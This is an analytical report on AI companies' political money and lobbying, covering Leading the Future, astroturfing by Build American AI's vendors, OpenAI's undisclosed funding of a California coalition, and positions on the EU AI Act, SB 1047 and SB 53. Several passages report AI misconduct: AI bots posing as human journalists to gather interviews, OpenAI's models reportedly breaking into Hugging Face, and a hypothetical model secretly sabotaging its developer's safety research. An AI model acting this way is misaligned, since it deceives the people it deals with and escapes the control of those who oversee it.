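Leamer may have been right about the company, but he may also have meant Brockman. People who followed the group often said "OpenAI" when they meant its president. Moore's article, for example, lists OpenAI among those who had put up the first $100 million. This is the likelier explanation, since both denials are categorical and a false one would be a serious risk for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. It explains less well why Leamer thought the funders had a say. If he meant Brockman, he was describing a donor who did more than give money and leave the decisions to others. But Leamer said he was not the person the funders talked to, so he may have known about their influence only second-hand.

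OpenAI's spokesperson also said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. They are not known to have given to it directly. But Leading the Future sent the nonprofit $500,000 on 9 October 2025, four weeks after the Brockmans had provided almost exactly half of Leading the Future's contributions. The transfer very probably included some of their money.

Transformer reports that Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws. Apart from the sums for its party arms, Leading the Future's filing for that year lists only the $500,000 transfer and about $539,000 in running costs. Build American AI presumably had other money that paid for most of the campaign, unless much of the campaign had not yet happened.

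### The "personal capacity" defence

Brockman is entitled to spend his own money on politics. If every executive's donation were treated as the employer's, Anthropic would also be responsible for the politics of each of its founders, and senior employees would have fewer political rights than anyone else. There are also signs that OpenAI and Leading the Future really disagreed. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the group and the company's global affairs team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

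Theodore Schleifer, who covers political money for the New York Times, says the point of giving in a personal capacity "is that you can have it both ways". The company can say that its founder acted alone if the gift becomes embarrassing, but can hint to politicians that it is generous to its friends when the gift is useful.

OpenAI has done the first of these, in June and on several other occasions, but there is less evidence that it has done the second. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. If he is right, the company gains whatever influence the money buys without having to claim the gift. But Kasten is describing what congressional staff assume. He doesn't report that an OpenAI lobbyist encouraged them, and nobody has published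 a message or meeting note in which one did.

Brockman made it harder to separate his political donations from OpenAI when he told WIRED in February that they served the company's founding mission. That was an odd thing to say about a gift that OpenAI wants nobody to associate with it, although a person can give privately to a cause that matches an employer's purpose, as a doctor might give to a cancer charity.

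Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, proposed a more useful test of the group's connection with OpenAI. As he understood it, the group would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and Lehane could still end it. If both claims were true, he wrote, the connection was real, and if not, he would apologise. Obsolete treats the lack of any correction as evidence that he was right, but people ignore posts for many reasons. Lehane's part in founding the group gives some support to the first claim, but no public evidence supports the second. The group kept operating after Brockman stopped giving, with twice as much money from Andreessen and Horowitz as it ever had from him, which suggests that OpenAI's people could have weakened it but probably could not have closed it.

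### The campaign against Alex Bores

On 17 November 2025 the group named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols. The group's leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold the country back in AI, in a statement quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

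Two opposing networks then spent AI money on the Democratic primary. Their combined spending is most often quoted as $21.3 million, from Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores through Think Big, and Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent $13.1 million supporting him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's spending higher, at about $15 million, which would bring the total above $23 million. On either count, most of the AI money in the race supported Bores.

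The group pooled its donations, so nobody can tell whose money paid for the advertisements. If the cost of the campaign against Bores is divided among donors in proportion to what they gave, the Brockmans' share was about $2.7 million.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. This was a poor victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin noted that the group did not celebrate and took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused the result. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its work on "strategic futures", wrote in an article republished by Encode that it would not be crazy to argue that the group "should have put its weight behind Bores", because Lasher also supports a moratorium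 on data centres and could do the industry more harm.

Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to raise the issue of AI. Still, he isn't in Congress.

### The other candidates and the November results

Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in spending by the network across 50 races. Half supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and the remaining 22%, or $8.2 million, opposed a single Democrat, Bores. Leading the Future spent the rest of its advertising money on people it wanted to please or help, despite its talk of opposing the industry's critics.

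Some of these candidates fit Rozen's description of candidates who oppose restrictions on AI. Andy Barr, running for the Senate in Kentucky, supports preemption. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state both say they oppose "heavy-handed" rules. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the group also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where state AI regulation was in dispute.

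Other endorsements do not fit this pattern well. In May the group endorsed three Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). Torres received $1.1 million in support. In the autumn the group spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin treat this as a departure from the group's original mission. They may be right, but it could equally have been an inexpensive way to win a legislator's goodwill, since by then the group was spending mostly in races that were not close.

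The network had put only $7.4 million into general election contests by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's findings. Its final general election spending was about $10 million. The summary also describes payments of more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. Sledge found that 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides went to contested general election races. Public anger about data centres and jobs had made the industry's support a liability.

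The group's largest late spending was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham, whom Andrews had called "Data Center Darline". About half of that came from Building the Future, a committee formed late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) records $2.51 million in spending by the committee, all on Graham. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs won the races they were always going to win, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

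The losses are weak evidence of what the donors wanted. Brockman gave in 2025, when Fairshake's record made the method look powerful, and the campaign's failure does not make opposing regulation more compatible with calling for it.

### Endorsing laws it had resisted

By then the group had changed some of its positions. In 2025 it campaigned for Congress to override state AI laws and warned against a "patchwork" of state rules. In spring 2026, Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, and Leading the Future endorsed Bores's RAISE Act.

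OpenAI had moved in the same direction just before, endorsing Illinois's SB 315 and suggesting that the bill, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could together set the standard for a federal law. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". Andreessen Horowitz had not done the same, and the American Innovators Network, another group that the firm backs, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. So Leading the Future sided with OpenAI, even though it had received twice as much from Andreessen Horowitz's founders as from the Brockmans. This is the best circumstantial evidence that OpenAI still had influence over the group. Transformer suggests that the group was trying to satisfy both camps by praising some state laws while continuing to back candidates opposed to strict regulation.

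The endorsements can also be explained without any influence from OpenAI. They conceded almost nothing, because Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it, and the RAISE Act was already law. Public opinion was shifting too, and Hashim and Irwin argue that voters had made preemption without an equivalent federal standard untenable. A group that wants one national rule can accept a good state law as the model for it while still wanting Congress to stop other states from writing their own. Leading the Future's strategists could have read the same polls as OpenAI and reached the same conclusion. Unless messages between them come to light, the order of events cannot show which explanation is right.

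### The case for Brockman and the group

Brockman has never described his gift as opposition to regulation. He wrote in a 2025 post that being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation: "It means being thoughtful." Hunt says the group is looking for members of Congress who can work together to pass a national framework.

Leading the Future and Public First both accept some guardrails and agree on matters such as protecting children online, according to an article republished by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. Their main dispute is whether a federal standard should replace state laws. A donor could sincerely believe that one federal law would be better than fifty state ones. The late endorsement of the RAISE Act and the money for Hoyle, Menendez and Torres's party colleagues who want AI regulated are both consistent with that belief.

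The group's first year is much harder to defend on these grounds. The group campaigned to preempt state laws without insisting on an equivalent federal standard to replace them. The one candidate it tried to defeat had written a law requiring only the largest companies to publish safety protocols. It is hard to think of a law that a "thoughtful" supporter of regulation would accept if he objects to that one. Brockman may have disliked the campaign, since he disagreed with some of the spending, but he has not said publicly which spending he meant.

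### Applying the four tests

The actor test treats Brockman and OpenAI separately. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist advised on the group's creation; both facts are proved. The claim that OpenAI also gave money is an allegation based on a text message from someone who may have been speaking loosely. The claim that OpenAI directed the group after its launch is inferred from the group's changes of position. This evidence is not enough to attribute the gift to OpenAI, but it does justify expecting a better explanation from Brockman, as the company's president, than he has given.

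The clearest policy conflict is over Bores's law, not over slowing AI. Within weeks of the primary in which Think Big opposed Bores, OpenAI was recommending his law as a model for Congress. If OpenAI had paid for the campaign, its spending would have plainly contradicted its position. Brockman's own statements are vaguer than the company's, so it is less clear that his donations conflict with them. Neither supporting preemption nor opposing a state legislator contradicts the agreement he signed in September.

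The timing test also mostly favours him. He began giving before any of the statements and stopped before most of them. But the group kept spending his money while OpenAI called for regulation, and he made no public attempt to stop it. On visibility, the group named the Brockmans as backers on the day it launched, and the federal filing lists the exact amounts they gave. The only money the public can't follow is what went on to Build American AI.

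OpenAI's president and his wife personally provided a third of the disclosed money for a network that tried to keep the author of an AI safety law out of Congress. OpenAI came to recommend that law as a model for the whole country. The record does not establish that OpenAI itself funded opposition to a pause, which would require both a payment from the company's accounts and a campaign against a pause. Build American AI's donor list could settle whether OpenAI made such a payment. The only evidence of a campaign against a pause is the group's general objection to rules that "unduly" delay AI, and its known campaigns concerned state laws and the people who write them.

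## Groups and campaigns that did not make their funders plain

Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not have to say who funds it. In the spring of 2026, reporters and a watchdog group found that contractors for the two organisations were also spreading messages under names that did not reveal a link to either one. At about the same time, child safety groups in California learned that OpenAI was paying for a coalition that had asked for their support. That coalition wanted California to regulate AI, while Build American AI was campaigning to stop states from doing so.

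### How a message loses its payer

A message with a hidden sponsor typically reaches the public in four steps:

1. A company or a wealthy person gives money to a nonprofit or a political committee.
2. The nonprofit or committee plans a campaign and hires an agency to run it.
3. The agency finds somebody to deliver the message, and may hire other firms to help.
4. An influencer, a website or an allied group presents the message to the public.

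Viewers of a television advertisement by Build American AI can see which group is behind it but not who its donors are, because the money became anonymous when it reached the nonprofit. If an influencer makes the same argument in a video without mentioning the group, viewers cannot see the nonprofit's involvement either. A committee that reports its donors hides less, since anyone who looks it up can find the funder. But people who get an email from a friendly-sounding coalition may not realise there is a committee to look up.

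The layers also make it easier for a funder to deny involvement. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) argues that super PACs, think tanks and PR firms deliberately keep enough distance from each other to have "plausible deniability". It concedes that those who deny involvement may be telling the truth. A donor who never asks about a campaign's methods can later say honestly that they did not know them. A contractor's actions are therefore poor evidence of what the donor ordered, and even if the donor did not know, someone at the nonprofit may have.

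### Build American AI's advertisements and influencers

When Build American AI began its campaign, the public knew which network was behind it but not whose money paid for it. Its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The advertisements would promote federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation, and the group seemed ready to target politicians who wanted state rules. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the strategists who run Leading the Future, announced that they would also challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

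Journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of a less visible campaign when someone offered her money to join it. Her May 2026 article for WIRED, quoted in Obsolete, described offers to pay influencers to present China's technological rise as a threat, including $5,000 for a single TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign for Build American AI, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Influencers could talk about the risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

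Concern about Chinese AI is legitimate, but most viewers would trust an opinion less if they knew that someone had paid $5,000 for it. They might also not realize what the campaign was for. Leading the Future has argued since its launch that the wrong rules would help China overtake the United States, so fear of China makes its case against state laws more persuasive. A video about Chinese apps and data privacy can strengthen that case without mentioning a law.

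The influencer campaign most clearly involves the network's leaders. According to Transformer, the agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto. If so, one of the two people who make all of Leading the Future's decisions was supervising the campaign, and the agency was not acting alone. There is no comparable evidence about the donors. Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz may not have known about the campaign before the article was published.

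Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, also accuses Build American AI of inventing public support. He notes that its list of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters came from extensive paid advertising. This charge is weaker, because people who sign up after seeing an advertisement are real people, even if they would not have organised themselves.

### The news site with no reporters

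In April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen said he was writing about a Tennessee AI bill for a site called The Wire by Acutus. He offered only a written interview, and the questions were loaded, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. Calvin sent the email to Johnston.

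Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. He ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly so and three articles as human work. Detectors can be wrong, but Johnston also examined the site's code, which anyone could read in a web browser. It included a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". The site also exposed its editing records. Whoever published the articles typically spent 44 seconds resolving the problems that an automated reviewer had flagged, and published 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as still needing revision.

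At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, gave the site an interview, though the questions he answered probably came from a machine. Fuller wrote that he was pleased to share his thoughts with a project by "a number of independent journalists".

Johnston's evidence about who paid for the site is much weaker. He found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes had written or shared two of them. Hynes is the president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm in New Hampshire. Many of the site's articles suited clients on Novus's public client list, including the drug makers' trade association, and one article quoted Hynes himself. The list also included Targeted Victory, the campaign firm that Moffatt founded. From this, Johnston inferred that Leading the Future might be using the site, and he put "OpenAI's super PAC" in his headline.

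Each step in the chain from the site to OpenAI adds doubt. Novus may have run the site, but Johnston did not find a contract or an invoice to prove it. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, so other clients could have been the site's main customers. Targeted Victory has clients besides Leading the Future, and the known donor from OpenAI is its president, not the company. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, which is fair. Johnston also raises the possibility, without confirming it, that the site ran on OpenAI's models, which would break the company's ban on using its products for political campaigning.

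Leading the Future then confirmed part of the story. In a statement that Obsolete reprints, it said that it had not heard of the site before Johnston's article, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended its work with that vendor. A firm that Leading the Future was paying had therefore used a platform that published fake journalism. The group did not name the firm or say what it had used the platform for. The firm is unlikely to be Targeted Victory, since Moffatt would have been dismissing his own company. A smaller subcontractor is more plausible, and in that case the group's leaders could have been unaware.

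The site's articles on AI criticised both Republican-led and Democratic-led states that regulate it, and cast suspicion on Anthropic. After an attack on Sam Altman's home, an article on the site also condemned PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* calls this a smear campaign that appears to lead to OpenAI. Of the activities with any link to Leading the Future, this comes closest to a paid campaign against a pause. But calling campaigners extremists is not quite the same as arguing against a pause, and nobody has shown who commissioned the article.

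Few people seem to have read the site, but its operators gave AI companies' crawlers broad permission to collect its pages and added files written for chatbots. Johnston takes these as signs that the operators wanted AI models to absorb the articles. If it had worked, someone asking a chatbot about an AI bill could have received the site's claims without seeing the site's name.

### The anonymous accounts

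Lorenz and Johnston later together linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear an AI catastrophe ("doomers" in online slang). The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them.

Two weeks before the attack on Altman, the John Doomer account responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The account also compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their remains, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centres. After the attack, several people associated with the super PAC blamed language of this kind for attacks on him.

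Transformer reports that in early June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. This is the most serious of the three episodes. Hiding a sponsor keeps readers from discounting a message, but the John Doomer account also gave them false evidence about another movement. Anyone who took it at face value would have thought an opponent of AI was threatening violence, when a contractor for an industry-funded group had written the threat.

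Build American AI blamed a vendor for the posts, but that doesn't explain who approved the idea. Its admission is consistent with having ordered fake accounts, having ordered "social media engagement" without asking what that meant, or having paid for something else. Ignorance was also a weaker excuse by June than it had been in April, because the network had just dismissed one vendor over the fake journalists and should have checked what the others were doing.

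Johnston has also documented spam accounts with sexualised profiles boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backs. Nobody has established who controlled the accounts, so they add little to the case.

Even if the donors didn't know about these methods beforehand, they could read about them from the end of April. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in an interview that the company wasn't "so much into the tactics". Obsolete asks whether he or Greg Brockman ever told the network to stop, and neither has publicly said that he did. Brockman did decide to give no more money, after what *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes as intense backlash, but that decision was not a public objection to these methods.

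### A coalition that OpenAI formed and funded

OpenAI's part in the California coalition is much easier to establish. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots met basic safety requirements. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by large technology companies. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

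Common Sense Media decided to propose a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 they announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it would require AI companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, stop targeting advertisements at children and submit to independent safety audits. California's attorney general would enforce it.

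Both partners gave their reasons publicly. Lehane told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers, and that OpenAI needed trust to keep its "societal license" to operate. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said that his group had written the measure to protect children and that polls showed overwhelming support for stronger rules. The partnership avoided an expensive fight between two measures that might have confused voters.

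On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that groups in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition had not known that OpenAI was behind it. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition's political committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, and the company had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. It is unclear how much of that money reached the coalition.

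In February, emails to child safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. By March, the committee's public affairs firms were instead asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" and no longer named OpenAI, even in small print. The coalition's home and membership pages also left out OpenAI.

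The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with fourteen member organisations. Two of them resigned when they found out that OpenAI was funding it, and a third learned of the funding only when the Standard's reporter called. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" and said the emails were misleading, though perhaps not outright lies. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay had already learned of OpenAI's role and declined to join. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin did not want the company to set the rules for its own dealings with children.

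Some journalists also misunderstood OpenAI's relationship with the Parents and Kids Safe AI coalition. In a summary of an NBC Bay Area broadcast, Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* describes the company as "joining forces with a group called" the coalition, which OpenAI's lawyers had founded.

The coalition shared its name with a measure OpenAI had supported in a press release, so a quick search could have revealed the connection. That makes this case less secretive than the anonymous accounts. But the emails could easily have mentioned the connection, and the likeliest reason they didn't is that some groups would have refused, as Golin did. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, told the Standard that the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", which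 means making a sponsored campaign look like a spontaneous public one.

Outside firms handled the coalition's outreach, and nobody has published evidence that an OpenAI executive approved the wording. But OpenAI's lawyers set up the committee and OpenAI was its only funder, so the company could have insisted that every email carry its name. It had far more control over the outreach than Leading the Future's donors had over Build American AI's vendors. OpenAI did not respond when Gizmodo asked about its involvement.

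### Money for a regulation that critics thought too weak

The coalition looks quite different from Build American AI by the policy test, because OpenAI said it wanted rules to protect children and paid to promote such rules. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined child safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. They argued that its protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies should not write the rules for harms they had caused. By then, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

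Common Sense Media called the measure the strongest of its kind in the country, but it could still have been weaker than the law California would otherwise have passed. Senator Steve Padilla, who had written an earlier chatbot law, told KQED that the measure would have been unnecessarily hard to amend because it would have gone into the state constitution.

Zukas and Gizmodo suspect a commercial motive, because the measure would have required age checks and Altman also helps lead a company that sells age verification. This is a conflict of interest, and OpenAI should have told the coalition's members about it, but it does not show why OpenAI supported the measure. Common Sense Media, which doesn't sell age verification, had been backing its own age verification mandate.

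In California, OpenAI's money therefore supported its stated position, without the usual gap between the two, but some of the people promoting that position did not know they were helping OpenAI. That is a problem even when the policy is good, because lawmakers give weight to child safety groups partly because they expect them to be independent of the companies under discussion. When fourteen such groups support a policy, they appear to have each judged it separately.

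The measure's backers put it on hold and turned to the state legislature after Common Sense Media met its opponents in February. The coalition named several assembly members as collaborators in its emails, but they told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill by Padilla and two assembly members on children's use of companion chatbots. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

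The new law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI eventually supported the law, which exposed it to some of the legal risk its critics had accused it of trying to avoid. It is unknown whether the coalition influenced the bill, although OpenAI mentioned its "leadership" on the ballot measure in its letter.

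### OpenAI's own standard

On 1 June, two months after the Standard's report, OpenAI set out how political groups working on AI should behave. It said they should be clear about their policy views, "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing. The company promised to keep making its own case "directly, transparently, and in our own name".

Build American AI's vendors failed this test. OpenAI says it did not fund or direct the group. If that is true, it had no duty to oversee the vendors, but its president had helped fund the wider network.

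OpenAI was responsible for the coalition, whose emails had not met the same standard. In OpenAI's favour, it published the standard after the emails went out and may have learned from the embarrassment. But in its June statement it promised to "keep" acting transparently, as if it had always done so, and did not mention the coalition. OpenAI's denial that it had donated to campaigns was accurate only if "campaigns" meant candidates' campaigns, because its money had paid for a ballot measure committee.

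OpenAI has held its critics to a strict standard of openness about funding. When it investigated organisations that had criticised it, its lawyer said the main goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", according to The Decoder. The company suspected a link to Elon Musk because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place, which the homeowners, an elderly couple, had named after their street.

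The August letter on SB 1119 did make it plain to Newsom who was behind it. OpenAI's name was at the top, and one of its vice presidents signed it.

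## Lobbying on the bills themselves, directly and through trade associations

In its August letter to Newsom, OpenAI named a single bill and listed the provisions it supported. Such a letter is better evidence of what a company wants than a speech in favour of regulation, because bills contain definitions, deadlines and penalties that a company can ask lawmakers to change.

A company that has called for regulation may still object to a particular bill, and it will usually say that it wanted amendments and did not oppose the bill itself. Sometimes that is true. To check, one has to identify the main new requirement the bill would place on companies and ask whether the amendments would keep it. It also helps to know whether the company supported the bill after getting what it asked for.

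### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements, including human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". In 2022, EU lawmakers were considering whether that class should include general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes what OpenAI told officials about this, using documents TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests.

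Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which included these requests:

- Do not treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default.
- Drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.
- Let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
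- Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then checks.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global rules.

OpenAI got most of what it wanted in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which still had to go through a final round of negotiations. The text no longer included the amendment about human-seeming content or earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It put powerful "foundation models" in their own category with fewer requirements, such as risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that a new exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions "very much meets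 the wishes of OpenAI".

The requests about safety updates and exam questions fixed flaws in the draft, since making a company wait for permission to repair its product doesn't make anyone safer. But keeping general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class removed the core duty from OpenAI and left it with the businesses that put OpenAI's models to risky uses. One argument for this is that a firm that screens job applicants with a model knows more about the hazards of screening than the model's developer does. However, only the developer knows how it trained and tested the model. Google and Microsoft had made the same request, so OpenAI's influence on the outcome is hard to separate from theirs.

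OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman testified, and its position may have changed in that time. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that the draft Act had "evolved substantially" since then. Altman also criticized the Act openly. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. However, OpenAI's specific requests were not public until TIME asked for the documents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

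### Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a plan, called a safety and security protocol, for preventing catastrophes such as mass casualties. The state could have sued for large penalties over an inadequate plan before anyone was hurt. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on what the plans should contain.

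Google registered its position on the bill as "Oppose Unless Amended", and Meta registered "Concerns". OpenAI opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" without achieving its goals. Elon Musk endorsed the bill.

Anthropic registered its position as "Support if Amended", and in July it sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter requesting changes (Anthropic, 2024). It accepted that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to dictate methods. It said that its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, and that applying the policy to a first product had still uncovered many ambiguities. It therefore proposed that companies design and publish their own plans and tell the truth about them. A developer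 would share liability for a catastrophe if a defective plan had contributed to it.

In August, after the committee amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one it had suggested. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the results it reported.

| What Anthropic asked for | Effect on the bill | Result by August 2024 |
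|---|---|---|
| Remove wording that might have prevented outside testing of an untested model | Fixed a drafting error | Not reported |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Removed a provision unrelated to catastrophes | Not reported |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Removed a check that Anthropic said federal rules already required | Not adopted |
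| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Weakened a duty | Not adopted |
| Protect fewer whistleblowers, excluding contractors | Weakened a duty | Not adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Removed the specialist regulator | Adopted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Let the state sue before any harm only over missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Removed the state's power to reject a weak plan | Partly adopted |
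| Consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding whether it is liable for a catastrophe | Added a penalty for weak plans | Adopted |

Anthropic's request to restrict lawsuits before any harm changed the core of the bill. Wiener's original version would have required companies to have an adequate plan. Anthropic wanted to keep the requirement to have a plan, but to rely mainly on the threat of liability after a disaster to make companies' plans adequate. That threat is weakest for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage. Anthropic stated its reasons openly and was probably right that regulators did not yet know what an adequate plan looked like, but it was asking for a different kind of law.

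Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it was not using its amendments to kill the bill. It had promised its support only if lawmakers adopted all the amendments, and they adopted only some, which gave it an easy excuse to oppose the bill. Amodei instead wrote to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this and did not quite endorse the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

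Amodei's 2026 proposal would let the government block dangerous models before they cause any harm. In 2024, Anthropic had resisted letting officials act before harm occurred. Amodei partly anticipated this change in his August 2024 letter, where he wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense once the industry had better-established practices, perhaps "in as little as 2-3 years". He made the new proposal just under two years later.

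### SB 53 and OpenAI's account of its own record

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It was the first American law of its kind, and it requires developers to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it because it was close to what the company had asked for the year before, and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction with room for improvement, but only after the legislature had passed it. OpenAI opposed the bill.

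By September 2026, Lehane was writing that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". OpenAI does support the law now, but his post gives no sign that the company had fought it. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed "some of these bills", but he was referring to four other California bills, and declining to endorse a bill is milder than opposing it.

But OpenAI's recent support for SB 53 is substantial. In August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law had not required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to require stronger security throughout development.

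These amendments would add duties, unlike OpenAI's main request in Europe. Their weakness is a narrow definition of a serious incident. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. It apparently would not cover a model that secretly sabotaged its own developer's safety research. Lehane's September post also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

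### The ten-year bar on state laws

While California was considering SB 53, Congress was debating a proposed moratorium that would stop states from enforcing such laws. *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* (2025), by Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, describes the moratorium as "heavily backed by Big Tech". OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium in 2025, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pushed for preemption. Anthropic opposed it.

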